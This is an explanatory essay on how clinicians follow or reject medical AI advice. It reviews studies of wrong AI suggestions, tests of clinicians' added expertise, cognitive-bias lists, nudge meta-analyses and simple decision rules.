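In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw 40 suggestions from a simulated AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. But the radiologists did not grade the mammograms before seeing the suggestions, so nobody can tell how many of these errors they would have made without advice.

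Physicians trained to use AI also make this mistake. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 trained physicians a language model's advice on six cases. One group received sound advice throughout and scored 84.9 per cent. The other received advice with planted errors in three cases and scored 73.3 per cent. If all cases counted equally and the whole difference arose in those three, the bad advice lowered accuracy in them by about 23 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show how the physicians would have done without it. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large the effect is.

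Planted errors may also be more or less convincing than real ones. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7 per cent), an expert who had been right followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the right side.

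The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. But the advice also moved more experts to the wrong side of the 25 per cent threshold than to the right side. Some of the 67 switches would probably have happened anyway, because an expert who looks at an image twice without AI may give estimates on different sides of the threshold. No group repeated the task without AI for comparison.

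Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI. The experts' final estimates behaved like a weighted average, with 0.55 on their own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts gave poor advice less weight than good advice, but they did not ignore it.

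*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found that correct AI advice helped radiographers more than wrong advice harmed them. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers in the study each received three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand. They judged the images alone, then saw a heat map of the areas the AI had relied on, and finally its verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points on examinations the AI got right and fell by 4.8 points on those it got wrong. Although the AI was right about only 12 of the 21, these changes average out to a gain of between five and six points. With wrong advice, students lost 9.6 points and qualified staff lost 4.3. Accuracy was low throughout, and over 40 per cent of the participants used a mobile phone, so the effects may differ in size on a hospital workstation.

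The harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the displayed AI prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist adopted the wrong prediction and lost accuracy as a result. That is 0.2 per cent of all assisted observations, but 10 per cent of those in which the AI was wrong. A hospital needs the first figure to estimate the total harm and the second to judge how well its pathologists resist bad advice.

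### Learning from patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop following bad advice once they see how their patients fare, in two experiments with 223 physicians.

In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered. Physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the less sensitive group, although the correct rating for both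 was 50.

The physicians' own decisions limited the evidence they saw. At these rates, a typical physician left only three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had little evidence of how such patients did without the drug. She also saw more recoveries in that group, about 19 compared with 14 in the other, because she had treated more of its patients. She could still have noticed that treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups.

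In the second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone. The physicians again trusted the labels and also failed to realize the drug was useless.

Physicians in the task had only the label to go on, so following it at first was reasonable, but they then failed to revise their opinion. Real patients provide more information, but the clinician who made the decision often learns the outcome months later or never. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians will learn from experience which advice to reject.

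### Right advice that clinicians reject

Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) studied how professional radiologists combine AI predictions with their own information. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the study found that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, and that the radiologists showed "automation neglect", giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information.

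Giving AI advice too little weight can change a treatment decision, even when the clinician adjusts her estimate in the right direction. In a hypothetical case, a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction rests on separate evidence and should multiply the odds by nine, which makes them 9 to 4 and the probability 69 per cent. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, she multiplies the odds by only three, the square root of nine, and arrives at 43 per cent. If her threshold for treatment is 50 per cent, she leaves the patient untreated when she should have treated.

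Neglect of this kind would reduce the benefit of good advice but would not normally remove it, so if the average gain was zero, some readings must have become worse. A follow-up analysis described in Axis Imaging News covered 140 radiologists, 15 diagnostic tasks and 324 patients. AI helped some radiologists and harmed others. Accurate predictions improved their performance and inaccurate ones reduced it. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not reliably predict whom AI would help, so a hospital could not use these traits to decide who should be free to override.

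Endoscopists looking for cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, also rejected good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, they disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 per cent of all cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow the AI, and they were more confident than the others whether or not the AI was right. The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as a possible explanation for the reluctance, but confidence could also explain it, because people who are sure of their own reading will reject a contrary opinion from anyone.

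Experience seems to make clinicians less willing to follow advice in general. In the pathology study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI, which reduces the harm from wrong advice but also the benefit from correct advice. In Rainey's study, qualified radiographers lost less from wrong advice than students did and gained slightly more from correct advice, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

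Physicians sometimes change their first answer after seeing AI advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of one patient with chest pain. Only 12 per cent initially chose the recommended response, a full dose of aspirin and referral to an emergency department. After the physicians had seen GPT-4's answers or questioned it themselves, their average score on four questions rose by about 18 points. Because the experiment used a single case and mostly sound advice, it shows that physicians will accept correction but not that they can recognize bad advice.

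Override rates from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans with an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of its positive findings at first and 12 per cent by the second year. Some rejected half and others almost none.

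If the share of false alarms stayed the same, the radiologists can't have been right both to reject 30 per cent of the alerts at the start and to reject 12 per cent later. Either they dismissed real clots at first, or they later accepted false alarms, or both. Patient mortality didn't change, but it is too insensitive a measure to show which happened. To tell, the hospital would have to find out which of the disputed patients had a clot.

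### Whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling Qazi's result automation bias, because physicians might do just as badly if the same wrong information came from a colleague or a textbook. The term implies that people trust a machine too much because it is a machine, and Qazi's trial did not compare AI advice with the same advice from other sources.

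An experiment could settle whether wrong advice does more harm when it is labelled as an AI's. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to three groups and give them all the same cases. One group would receive no advice, one would receive wrong advice labelled as an AI's, and one would receive the same words labelled as a specialist's. If the groups got 80, 60 and 60 per cent right, the wrong advice would have lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the AI label would have contributed nothing to that drop. If the group with the specialist's label got 70 per cent right instead, the AI label would account for half of the AI group's drop. The researchers should also test correct advice under both labels, because clinicians might trust the AI more whatever it recommends.

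The group without advice is necessary because some patients are hard to diagnose with or without AI. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they did not see its prediction. Rainey's participants showed the opposite pattern. Before they saw any advice, they were right on 62 per cent of the examinations the AI got wrong and 49 per cent of those it got right. A researcher who only compares cases with right and wrong advice could therefore overstate or understate the harm of wrong advice.

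*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis as an AI with and without seeing its advice. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI made suggestions in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for those who did not see it. So most of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have occurred without the advice. The 17-point difference may be an effect of seeing the advice, but it could also have arisen by chance (P = 0.09).

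In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as an AI's. Wrong advice made physicians significantly less accurate, whether or not it was labelled as an AI's. The experiment used only eight cases, and most of its participants were less experienced physicians.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study from October 2026 with a similar result. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed it came from an AI or a human. This supports the objection of Zwaan and her co-authors, but equal adoption overall does not prove that clinicians adopt wrong advice equally often from both sources, which is the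 question in dispute.

Some evidence points the other way. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards another person's advice, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54 per cent of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Their own pathologists moved about halfway. These figures come from different tasks and people, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the stated source of the advice. Vinas and colleagues' work also fits the objection. In an earlier version, internet volunteers made the same mistake as the physicians, although nobody had told them that the labels came from an AI.

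On present evidence, "following wrong advice" describes these results more accurately than "automation bias". A hospital has to account for the harm under either name, but the name may affect which remedy it chooses. Warning clinicians about computers would do little if a confident colleague can mislead them just as easily. An AI can still do more damage than a colleague because it may give the same wrong advice to every clinician in the hospital.

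### Testing whether clinicians know something the AI does not

The experiments show that clinicians often choose badly between their own judgment and the AI's, but the clinicians may still have had something to contribute. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for whether an expert's judgment adds anything.

The test compares patients for whom the algorithm has identical inputs. Let X be those inputs, Y the patient's outcome, and Ŷ the physician's decision. If the physician has no useful information beyond X, then among patients with the same X her decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes, meaning Y and Ŷ are independent given X.

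To check whether a physician uses information outside X, researchers pair patients who have the same or nearly the same X. For each pair, a computer randomly decides, with even odds, whether to swap the physician's two decisions. It repeats this to create, say, 1,000 artificial sets of records and counts the errors in each. If the physician has no extra information, swapping her decisions should raise the number of errors about as often as it lowers it. If almost all the artificial sets contain more errors than the real one, she was probably using information outside X.

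Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score estimates the risk from nine items, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can ask about. The researchers considered an admission justified if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They also considered a discharge an error if the patient had to return within 30 days.

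The physicians admitted 86 per cent of patients, with a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a specificity of 24 per cent. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have lowered sensitivity to 98 per cent and raised specificity to 33 per cent. Overall accuracy would have risen from 55 to 60 per cent, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy might have replaced the physicians' judgment with the score.

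The test gave a reason not to do so. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items, swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs. In each of these, physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. They had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 pairs and the other patient in 2. A split at least that favourable would occur by chance less than once in a billion attempts.

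Patients admitted to hospital are more likely to receive an urgent procedure, which can affect the recorded outcome. Admissions could therefore look justified even if the physician had no extra information. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited in their study because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on the procedure, and because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. It is still the main reason to doubt their result.

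The finding concerns a score with nine inputs. An AI that uses the whole medical record might already take the blood thinners into account. A hospital can test whether clinicians' first judgments add anything to such an AI's prediction by using that prediction as X, which means pairing patients with the same predicted risk. Pairing patients on every input would not work for scans, because no two scans are alike.

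Even a clear result on this test would show only that improvement is possible, not that clinicians override well. The physicians in this study had useful information and still made more errors than the score, mostly by admitting people who could have gone home. The hospital would still have to find out when the extra information justifies overriding the score.

### Which cues justify overriding

A cue is useful if it picks out disagreements in which the clinician is right more often than the AI. At the hospital with 500 scans, the AI was right in 50 of the 80 disagreements. Suppose a cue is present in 20 of the 80, and clinicians are right in 15 of those. If they override the AI only when they see the cue, they get those 15 right, and they get 45 of the other 60 right by following the AI. They make 60 correct decisions in total, compared with 50 if they always follow the AI.

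| Cue | What researchers have tested | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| a decisive fact the AI did not receive | physicians can have useful information that a simple score lacks | that they will override only when they have such a fact |
| a patient unlike the training data | an AI can lose accuracy on images from a new source | that clinicians can recognize the patients affected |
| poor input quality | no direct test in these experiments | that a bad scan misleads the AI more than the clinician |
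| low stated confidence | software can use AI scores to select cases after local tuning | that clinicians can use the stated figure in the same way |
| no cited source supports the answer | the AI is wrong more often, but physicians' overrides still mostly fail | that a stricter check of the sources would work better |
| a bare feeling that the answer is wrong | free overriding of a more accurate AI often does more harm than good | that a particular clinician's feelings are reliable |

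The best reason to override is still a decisive fact, as in a broken-leg case. For example, a physician who knows that a bleeding patient takes blood thinners has reason to distrust a low Glasgow-Blatchford score. But none of the experiments on wrong advice required clinicians to name such a fact, so they cannot show how well such a requirement would work.

A mismatch between patients and an AI's training data is easier to detect in a group than in one patient. Rainey's AI performed well on images from the collection used to develop it, but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. A hospital can discover such a drop by checking the AI on its own patients. A clinician who suspects a mismatch in a single patient would need to know who was in the training data, and an unusual patient may be difficult for her as well as for the AI.

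The same problem arises when the input is poor. If a scan is blurred and the radiologist has no other information, her reading may be no better than the AI's, and she should repeat the scan if she can. She has a stronger case for overriding the AI if she can examine the patient or consult an earlier image.

An AI's stated confidence can be badly misleading. The AI in Rainey's study was 99.3 per cent confident in one diagnosis that missed an abnormality and 83.6 per cent confident in a correct one. The routing software CoDoC could use AI scores because it had learned from past cases whether the AI or clinicians did better at each score. A clinician who sees only a percentage doesn't have that information.

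Chanda and colleagues tested a cue most directly, by recording whether physicians thought the cited sources supported the AI's answer. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician or the AI was right, but not both.

| Physician's view of the sources | AI right: advice adopted | AI wrong: own answer kept | Correct overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 | 8 of 36 |
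| none supports the answer | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 23 of 56 |
| all decisions | 110 of 171 | 31 of 48 | **31 of 92** |

When physicians found no support for the advice, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also two-thirds of the right advice. Fewer than half of their overrides were correct. A missing or irrelevant source is therefore a good reason to look again, but it did not justify preferring the physician's answer. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. The numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to accept an answer may have been more likely to think a source supported it.

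A clinician's unexplained feeling that the AI is wrong is the least supported reason to override it. Pathologists who were more confident in their own estimates relied less on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues did not show that this confidence was justified. But the emergency physicians' decisions did contain useful information, and some of it may have been an impression they could not have explained. Until a hospital has found from its records that such feelings are usually right, a clinician should look for a fact to support hers before she overrides a more accurate AI.

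## Whether lists of biases can guide design

Psychologists and behavioural economists have compiled long lists of errors that clinicians make with AI advice, such as automation bias and algorithm aversion. Designers of decision support often turn to these lists for ideas. To be useful to them, a list would need to specify which errors to expect from which clinicians, and what changes to the software would reduce them.

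### How researchers compiled the lists

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "cognitive bias" in the early 1970s, according to *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*. They meant systematic errors, which lean in one direction and so do not cancel out over many judgments. They traced these errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that save effort and often work. For example, people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall cases of it. This shortcut can lead to availability bias, as when a physician who saw a case of meningitis last week overestimates the next patient's chance of having it.

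Researchers need a correct answer before they can call someone else's biased. *Heuristics and biases*, a 1999 essay by Elstein, describes the usual method of comparing clinicians' judgments with Bayes' theorem, the formal rule for updating a probability. When a disease is rare, most positive results can be false alarms, as in mammography screening. A physician neglects this rarity if they assume that, because a test detects 90 per cent of cases, a patient with a positive result has a 90 per cent chance of disease.

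Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, adapted this work for clinicians. Croskerry (2002) listed "cognitive disposition to respond" among the strategies of emergency physicians, alongside pattern recognition and ruling out the worst case. The lists have since grown, and in *Clarifying the muddle*, Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) count more than 100 named biases in medicine. The best known include anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information), premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before verifying it) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

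The evidence covers far fewer biases than the lists do. *Cognitive biases and heuristics in medical decision making* (2015), by Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger, reviewed 213 studies published between 1980 and 2013 and found 19 types of bias or heuristic. Only 73 of the studies (34 per cent) examined medical personnel, and 77 per cent of the 213 used hypothetical cases. Researchers confirmed a bias or heuristic in 68 per cent of the 213 studies, but that figure does not measure how many clinicians have a bias or how often it affects a patient.

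Estimates of how common each bias is vary widely. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* compares the three most comprehensive studies in an earlier review and reports ranges of 5.9 to 87.8 per cent for anchoring and 7.8 to 75.6 per cent for availability bias. A designer who read only one of those studies might think anchoring is negligible or nearly universal, depending on the study.

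### The case for using the lists with AI

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, argue that regulators and developers have worked hard on the accuracy of medical AI but paid too little attention to the people who use it. They want researchers to find out which biases affect the use of a particular system, and designers to build countermeasures into its interface. In their example, an AI estimates a patient's chance of surviving for a year after a procedure. The physician then answers on-screen questions about which other clinical or social factors she has considered and which colleagues she has consulted. Answering might make her less hasty in accepting the estimate, and her answers would give researchers a record of how she reached her decision.

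The proposal is attractive in practice because a hospital can change a screen for everyone at once but has to train clinicians one by one. However, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke concede that few such ideas have reached AI systems or clinical trials. Several of the experiments they cite to support prompting reflection were about political discussion or online privacy settings, and it is unclear whether the same prompts would work on a clinician with a patient waiting.

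Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, starts from the errors physicians make when they use AI advice. He asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's advice, and then with the advice and an explanation. The physicians made 330 diagnoses in all and described their reasoning aloud. He distinguishes three errors. In a true conflict error, the physician rejects correct advice. In a false conflict error, she abandons a correct answer for wrong advice. In a false confirmation error, she and the AI are both wrong, and its agreement leaves her mistake in place.

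False confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of the errors, and a study that looked only at disagreements would have missed it. Rosenbacke also reanalysed 4,512 diagnoses of possible melanoma by 109 clinicians. New false conflict errors cancelled most of the improvement from accepting correct advice.

A hospital can count all three errors from its records of the first judgment, the advice and the final decision. Their causes are harder to establish. Rosenbacke links true conflict errors to commitment bias, the tendency to cling to a first decision, and false confirmation errors to confirmation bias. But in a false confirmation error, the physician made the wrong diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. To measure the harm from the AI's agreement, researchers would have to ask some physicians to reconsider without AI advice. If physicians corrected 10 of 100 wrong diagnoses on their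 own but only 4 of 100 after the AI agreed, the agreement would explain 6 of the 96 errors that remained.

### From a named bias to a design choice

Designers have had few trials to draw on. A search of three databases for 2016 and 2017 found only ten distinct studies that applied behavioural economics or related psychology to decision support or similar health decisions. The software in these studies helped clinicians choose treatments and preventive care, not make diagnoses. Four ideas show how a designer can turn a listed bias into a change on the screen.

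Defaults exploit status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. In a study of 2,144 patients in a surgical intensive care unit, Bourdeaux and colleagues examined ventilators whose default settings gave smaller breaths, as guidelines recommend. Clinicians' choices changed, but the unit also had a dashboard that warned of excessive volumes, so the default's own effect is unknown. An AI system could fill in its recommended treatment on the order form as a default that the clinician could change. She would then be more likely to follow the advice whether it was right or wrong, so the hospital should do this only where the AI is clearly more accurate than clinicians.

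The framing effect occurs when wording or arranging the same information differently changes people's choices. In a well-known experiment, people imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. When they read how many patients survived each treatment, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent when they read how many died. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether the layout of a treatment menu affected primary care clinicians' choices for hypothetical respiratory infections. Clinicians chose aggressive treatments, such as broad-spectrum antibiotics, 11.5 per cent less often when the menu grouped those treatments together than when it listed them individually.

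Framing does not always affect physicians much. Christensen and colleagues tested it on students, residents and physicians and found a minimal effect in only two of eight cases. A designer who uses framing to influence decisions also has to know which choice is better. "A 10 per cent chance of cancer" may prompt more biopsies than "a 90 per cent chance that this is harmless". If a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a needless biopsy, a biopsy is justified when the chance of cancer is above 9.1 per cent, so the more alarming wording leads to the right decision.

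Social norms affect people who care what their colleagues think. In a trial on antibiotics for respiratory infections, some clinicians received emails telling them whether they were among the top performers. Others had to type a reason for prescribing antibiotics into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. Both changes significantly reduced prescribing. In a before-and-after study of repeat CT scans, clinicians who wanted to override an alert had to select a reason from a list. This requirement increased the alert's effect by 23 per cent in relative terms, and the system prevented about 1 in 13 repeat orders overall.

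A hospital could likewise ask clinicians for a reason whenever they override an AI. This would suit a rule that limits overriding to broken-leg cases, but it would also make deferring easier than overriding. A clinician who accepts wrong advice would not have to explain why, unless the hospital also asked for reasons from a sample of those who agreed.

Anchoring is the hardest of the four to apply. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* reports that residents diagnosed written cases significantly less accurately when the cases contained a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease. Hiding the software's advice until the clinician has made a first judgment would keep the advice from becoming her anchor, but she may then anchor on her own judgment, as Rosenbacke's stubborn physicians seem to have done. In the trial reported by The Brighter Side of News, clinicians who saw the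 AI's opinion first did slightly better than those who saw it afterwards, although a designer worried about anchoring on the AI's advice would expect the opposite.

### Opposite errors on the same list

Automation bias and algorithm aversion raise the same difficulty. Both are on the lists, so a researcher can label the error whether clinicians accept too much advice or too little. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke acknowledge that findings on aversion are inconsistent.

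A designer who expects the wrong bias can do harm. At the hospital with 500 scans, the AI was right in 50 of the 80 disagreements. If clinicians accept its advice in 60 per cent of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, they decide 42 of the 80 correctly. If a designer who fears automation bias then adds a warning, and acceptance falls to 40 per cent, they decide only 38 correctly.

Researchers also use several names for a clinician's rejection of correct advice. Campagner and colleagues call it self-anchoring bias, Rosenbacke calls it commitment bias, and others call it algorithm aversion or automation neglect. These names suggest different remedies. If the clinician is attached to her first answer, the software could show its advice before she commits to one, but if she distrusts algorithms, she may need evidence of the software's accuracy. The record of her three judgments is the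 same in either case, so the designer has to try the remedies to learn which one helps.

*Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* notes that researchers call a shortcut a heuristic if it leads to the correct diagnosis and a bias if it does not. Clinicians cannot apply these labels until they know the correct diagnosis, so the labels cannot help them reach it.

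Defenders of the lists can reply that opposite biases may occur under different conditions. *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that people who have seen an AI make a mistake may turn to a human adviser even if the AI is usually better. This implies that clinicians will follow less advice, including good advice, just after a visible error, and a designer can test that prediction. Amoretti and Lalumera cite evidence that computer aids can help inexperienced readers of scans but impair experts. Including such conditions would make the lists much more useful, but most definitions leave them out.

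### Seeing bias after a bad outcome

Hospitals often look for biases when they review a case that went wrong. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) tested how well physicians can do this. Thirty-seven physicians received eight cases and a list of biases to look for. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was barely better than chance.

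The physicians themselves showed hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome of a decision changes how people judge it. Reviewers of AI errors are likely to show it too. If a physician followed wrong advice, reviewers may blame automation bias, though they would have praised the same decision had the advice been right.

In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, all 24 residents who presented cases at a hospital conference identified biases in their own reasoning, averaging 3.7 per case. The exercise may have taught them to think about their decisions. But if every presenter finds a bias, finding one doesn't help show which errors were caused by bias. A hospital could test its reviewers by hiding the outcomes and mixing in cases that ended well.

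This objection does not apply to controlled experiments, where researchers control what physicians have seen and do not have to guess at a bias from the outcome. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede and colleagues had residents work on a set of cases and later showed them similar-looking patients with different diseases. The residents tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. But availability can also help. In two dermatology studies, a previous example of a disease made later diagnoses of it more accurate.

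### Bias or missing knowledge

Several of Zwaan's co-authors think the lists distract from a simpler cause of diagnostic errors, which is that clinicians often do not know enough. In an earlier study, Zwaan and others reviewed the records of successive patients with chronic lung disease, including those whose care had gone well, and found signs that clinicians knew too little. In three other studies, courses that taught medical students or residents to recognize specific biases did not reduce diagnostic errors.

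Another experiment compared two checklists. One asked general questions, such as whether the clinician had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, and had no significant benefit. The other listed 25 diagnoses that could explain the patient's condition and significantly improved accuracy. The result favours software that suggests diagnoses over software that warns clinicians about flaws in their thinking.

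Others disagree about the cause. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, hold that most diagnostic errors do not come from a lack of medical knowledge, and that anchoring and premature closure are the most common causes. They say these biases seem to be more common in experts, which would be strange if lack of knowledge were the main problem. Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* also concludes that more errors involve faulty thinking than lack of knowledge. Graber and colleagues associated about two-thirds of 100 diagnostic errors with a cognitive bias, mainly premature closure. But they examined cases already known to be errors, and Zwaan's experiment suggests that reviewers who know a diagnosis was wrong see too much bias.

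The two explanations overlap. A physician may stop looking because she has never heard of the disease that would explain the remaining symptoms. Telling her to keep an open mind will not help, but naming the disease might. If she knows the disease but did not think of it, naming it might also help by reminding her of it.

Some remedies for bias depend on what the clinician already knows. In deliberate reflection, which Mamede and colleagues developed, the clinician writes down the findings that do not fit her diagnosis and then considers alternatives. In one experiment, it helped residents with complex cases and students with simple ones, perhaps because students did not know enough to solve the complex cases. Software that asks a clinician to question the AI's advice may have the same limit. In Rainey's study of X-rays, wrong advice reduced students' accuracy more than that of qualified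 radiographers.

Clinicians also have to notice when they need the remedy. Monteiro and colleagues let residents choose which of their diagnoses to review. The residents had misdiagnosed about half of the cases, but they changed only 8 per cent of those diagnoses.

### How much nudges achieve

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. Examples include a default, a reworded risk and a message about colleagues. Mertens and colleagues pooled the research on nudges in 2022. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, they used more than 200 studies and 440 effect sizes, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, an effect of that size would put the average nudged person ahead of about 67 per cent of people who were not nudged.

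Journals publish striking results more readily than failures, so the average effect in published studies can be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with statistical models that adjust for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). The team also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study, because some studies had several.

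| Nudges | Average before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.43 | **0.04** | 0.11 |
| information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | **0.12** | 0.23 |
| assistance with carrying out a decision | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| nudges about health, of any type | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With an average effect of 0.04, the typical nudged person would score higher than about 52 per cent of people who were not nudged. The paper's title is easy to misread, because finding no evidence of an effect is different from showing that there is none. For all nudges together, the corrected data fit an effect and no effect about equally well. For health nudges, they fit no effect about nine times better than an effect. For nudges that change the structure of choices, the data are again inconclusive, and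 the most precise results point towards an effect.

The effects of nudges also vary widely around the average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, note that even if publication bias is severe, 95 per cent of the effects would lie within about one standard deviation on either side of an average of 0.08. Some nudges may therefore work very well and others backfire. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as one of the few nudges for which designers can expect a large and consistent effect.

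Most of this research concerned the public, and clinicians may respond differently. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of messages about what other people do for their health. The small average effect disappeared after correction for publication bias. But the antibiotics trial showed clinicians how their own work compared with their peers', which is more personal than a general message about healthy habits.

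*Enhancing goals of care discussions* examines nudges that encourage clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. Across 37 studies, these nudges multiplied the odds of a discussion by 4.17 on average. If 10 per cent of patients would otherwise have had one, that would raise the share to 32 per cent. But in a new setting, the nudges could be expected to multiply the odds by anywhere from 0.37 to 46.74, so the share could fall to 4 per cent or rise to 84 per cent. None of the randomized trials had a low risk of bias.

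Designers also need to know what clinicians already want. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge works just as well when people know about it, but its effect depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. Making the AI's advice the default might therefore help busy clinicians follow it if they already trust the AI, but have little effect on those who think the AI is wrong.

### Simple rules as an alternative

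The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues reject the assumption that mental shortcuts are mainly a source of error. They argue that a simple rule can match a complex model, and sometimes beat it, because it ignores information that would mislead. When data come from only a few patients, a rule with two or three questions is less likely than a model with many weights to fit chance patterns along with real ones. Amoretti and Lalumera give the example of a patient with the textbook signs of appendicitis. A physician who recognizes the pattern can act quickly and will usually be right, though the same shortcut may fail when the signs are unusual.

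Such rules are often fast-and-frugal trees, short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. Lee Green and David Mehr published the best-known medical example in 1997. It helps a physician decide whether to send a patient with a suspected heart attack to the coronary care unit or to a regular nursing bed.

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the trace that heart attacks often alter? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
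2. If it does not, is chest pain the patient's main complaint? If it is not, use a regular bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of five other warning signs? If so, choose coronary care, and if not, a regular bed.

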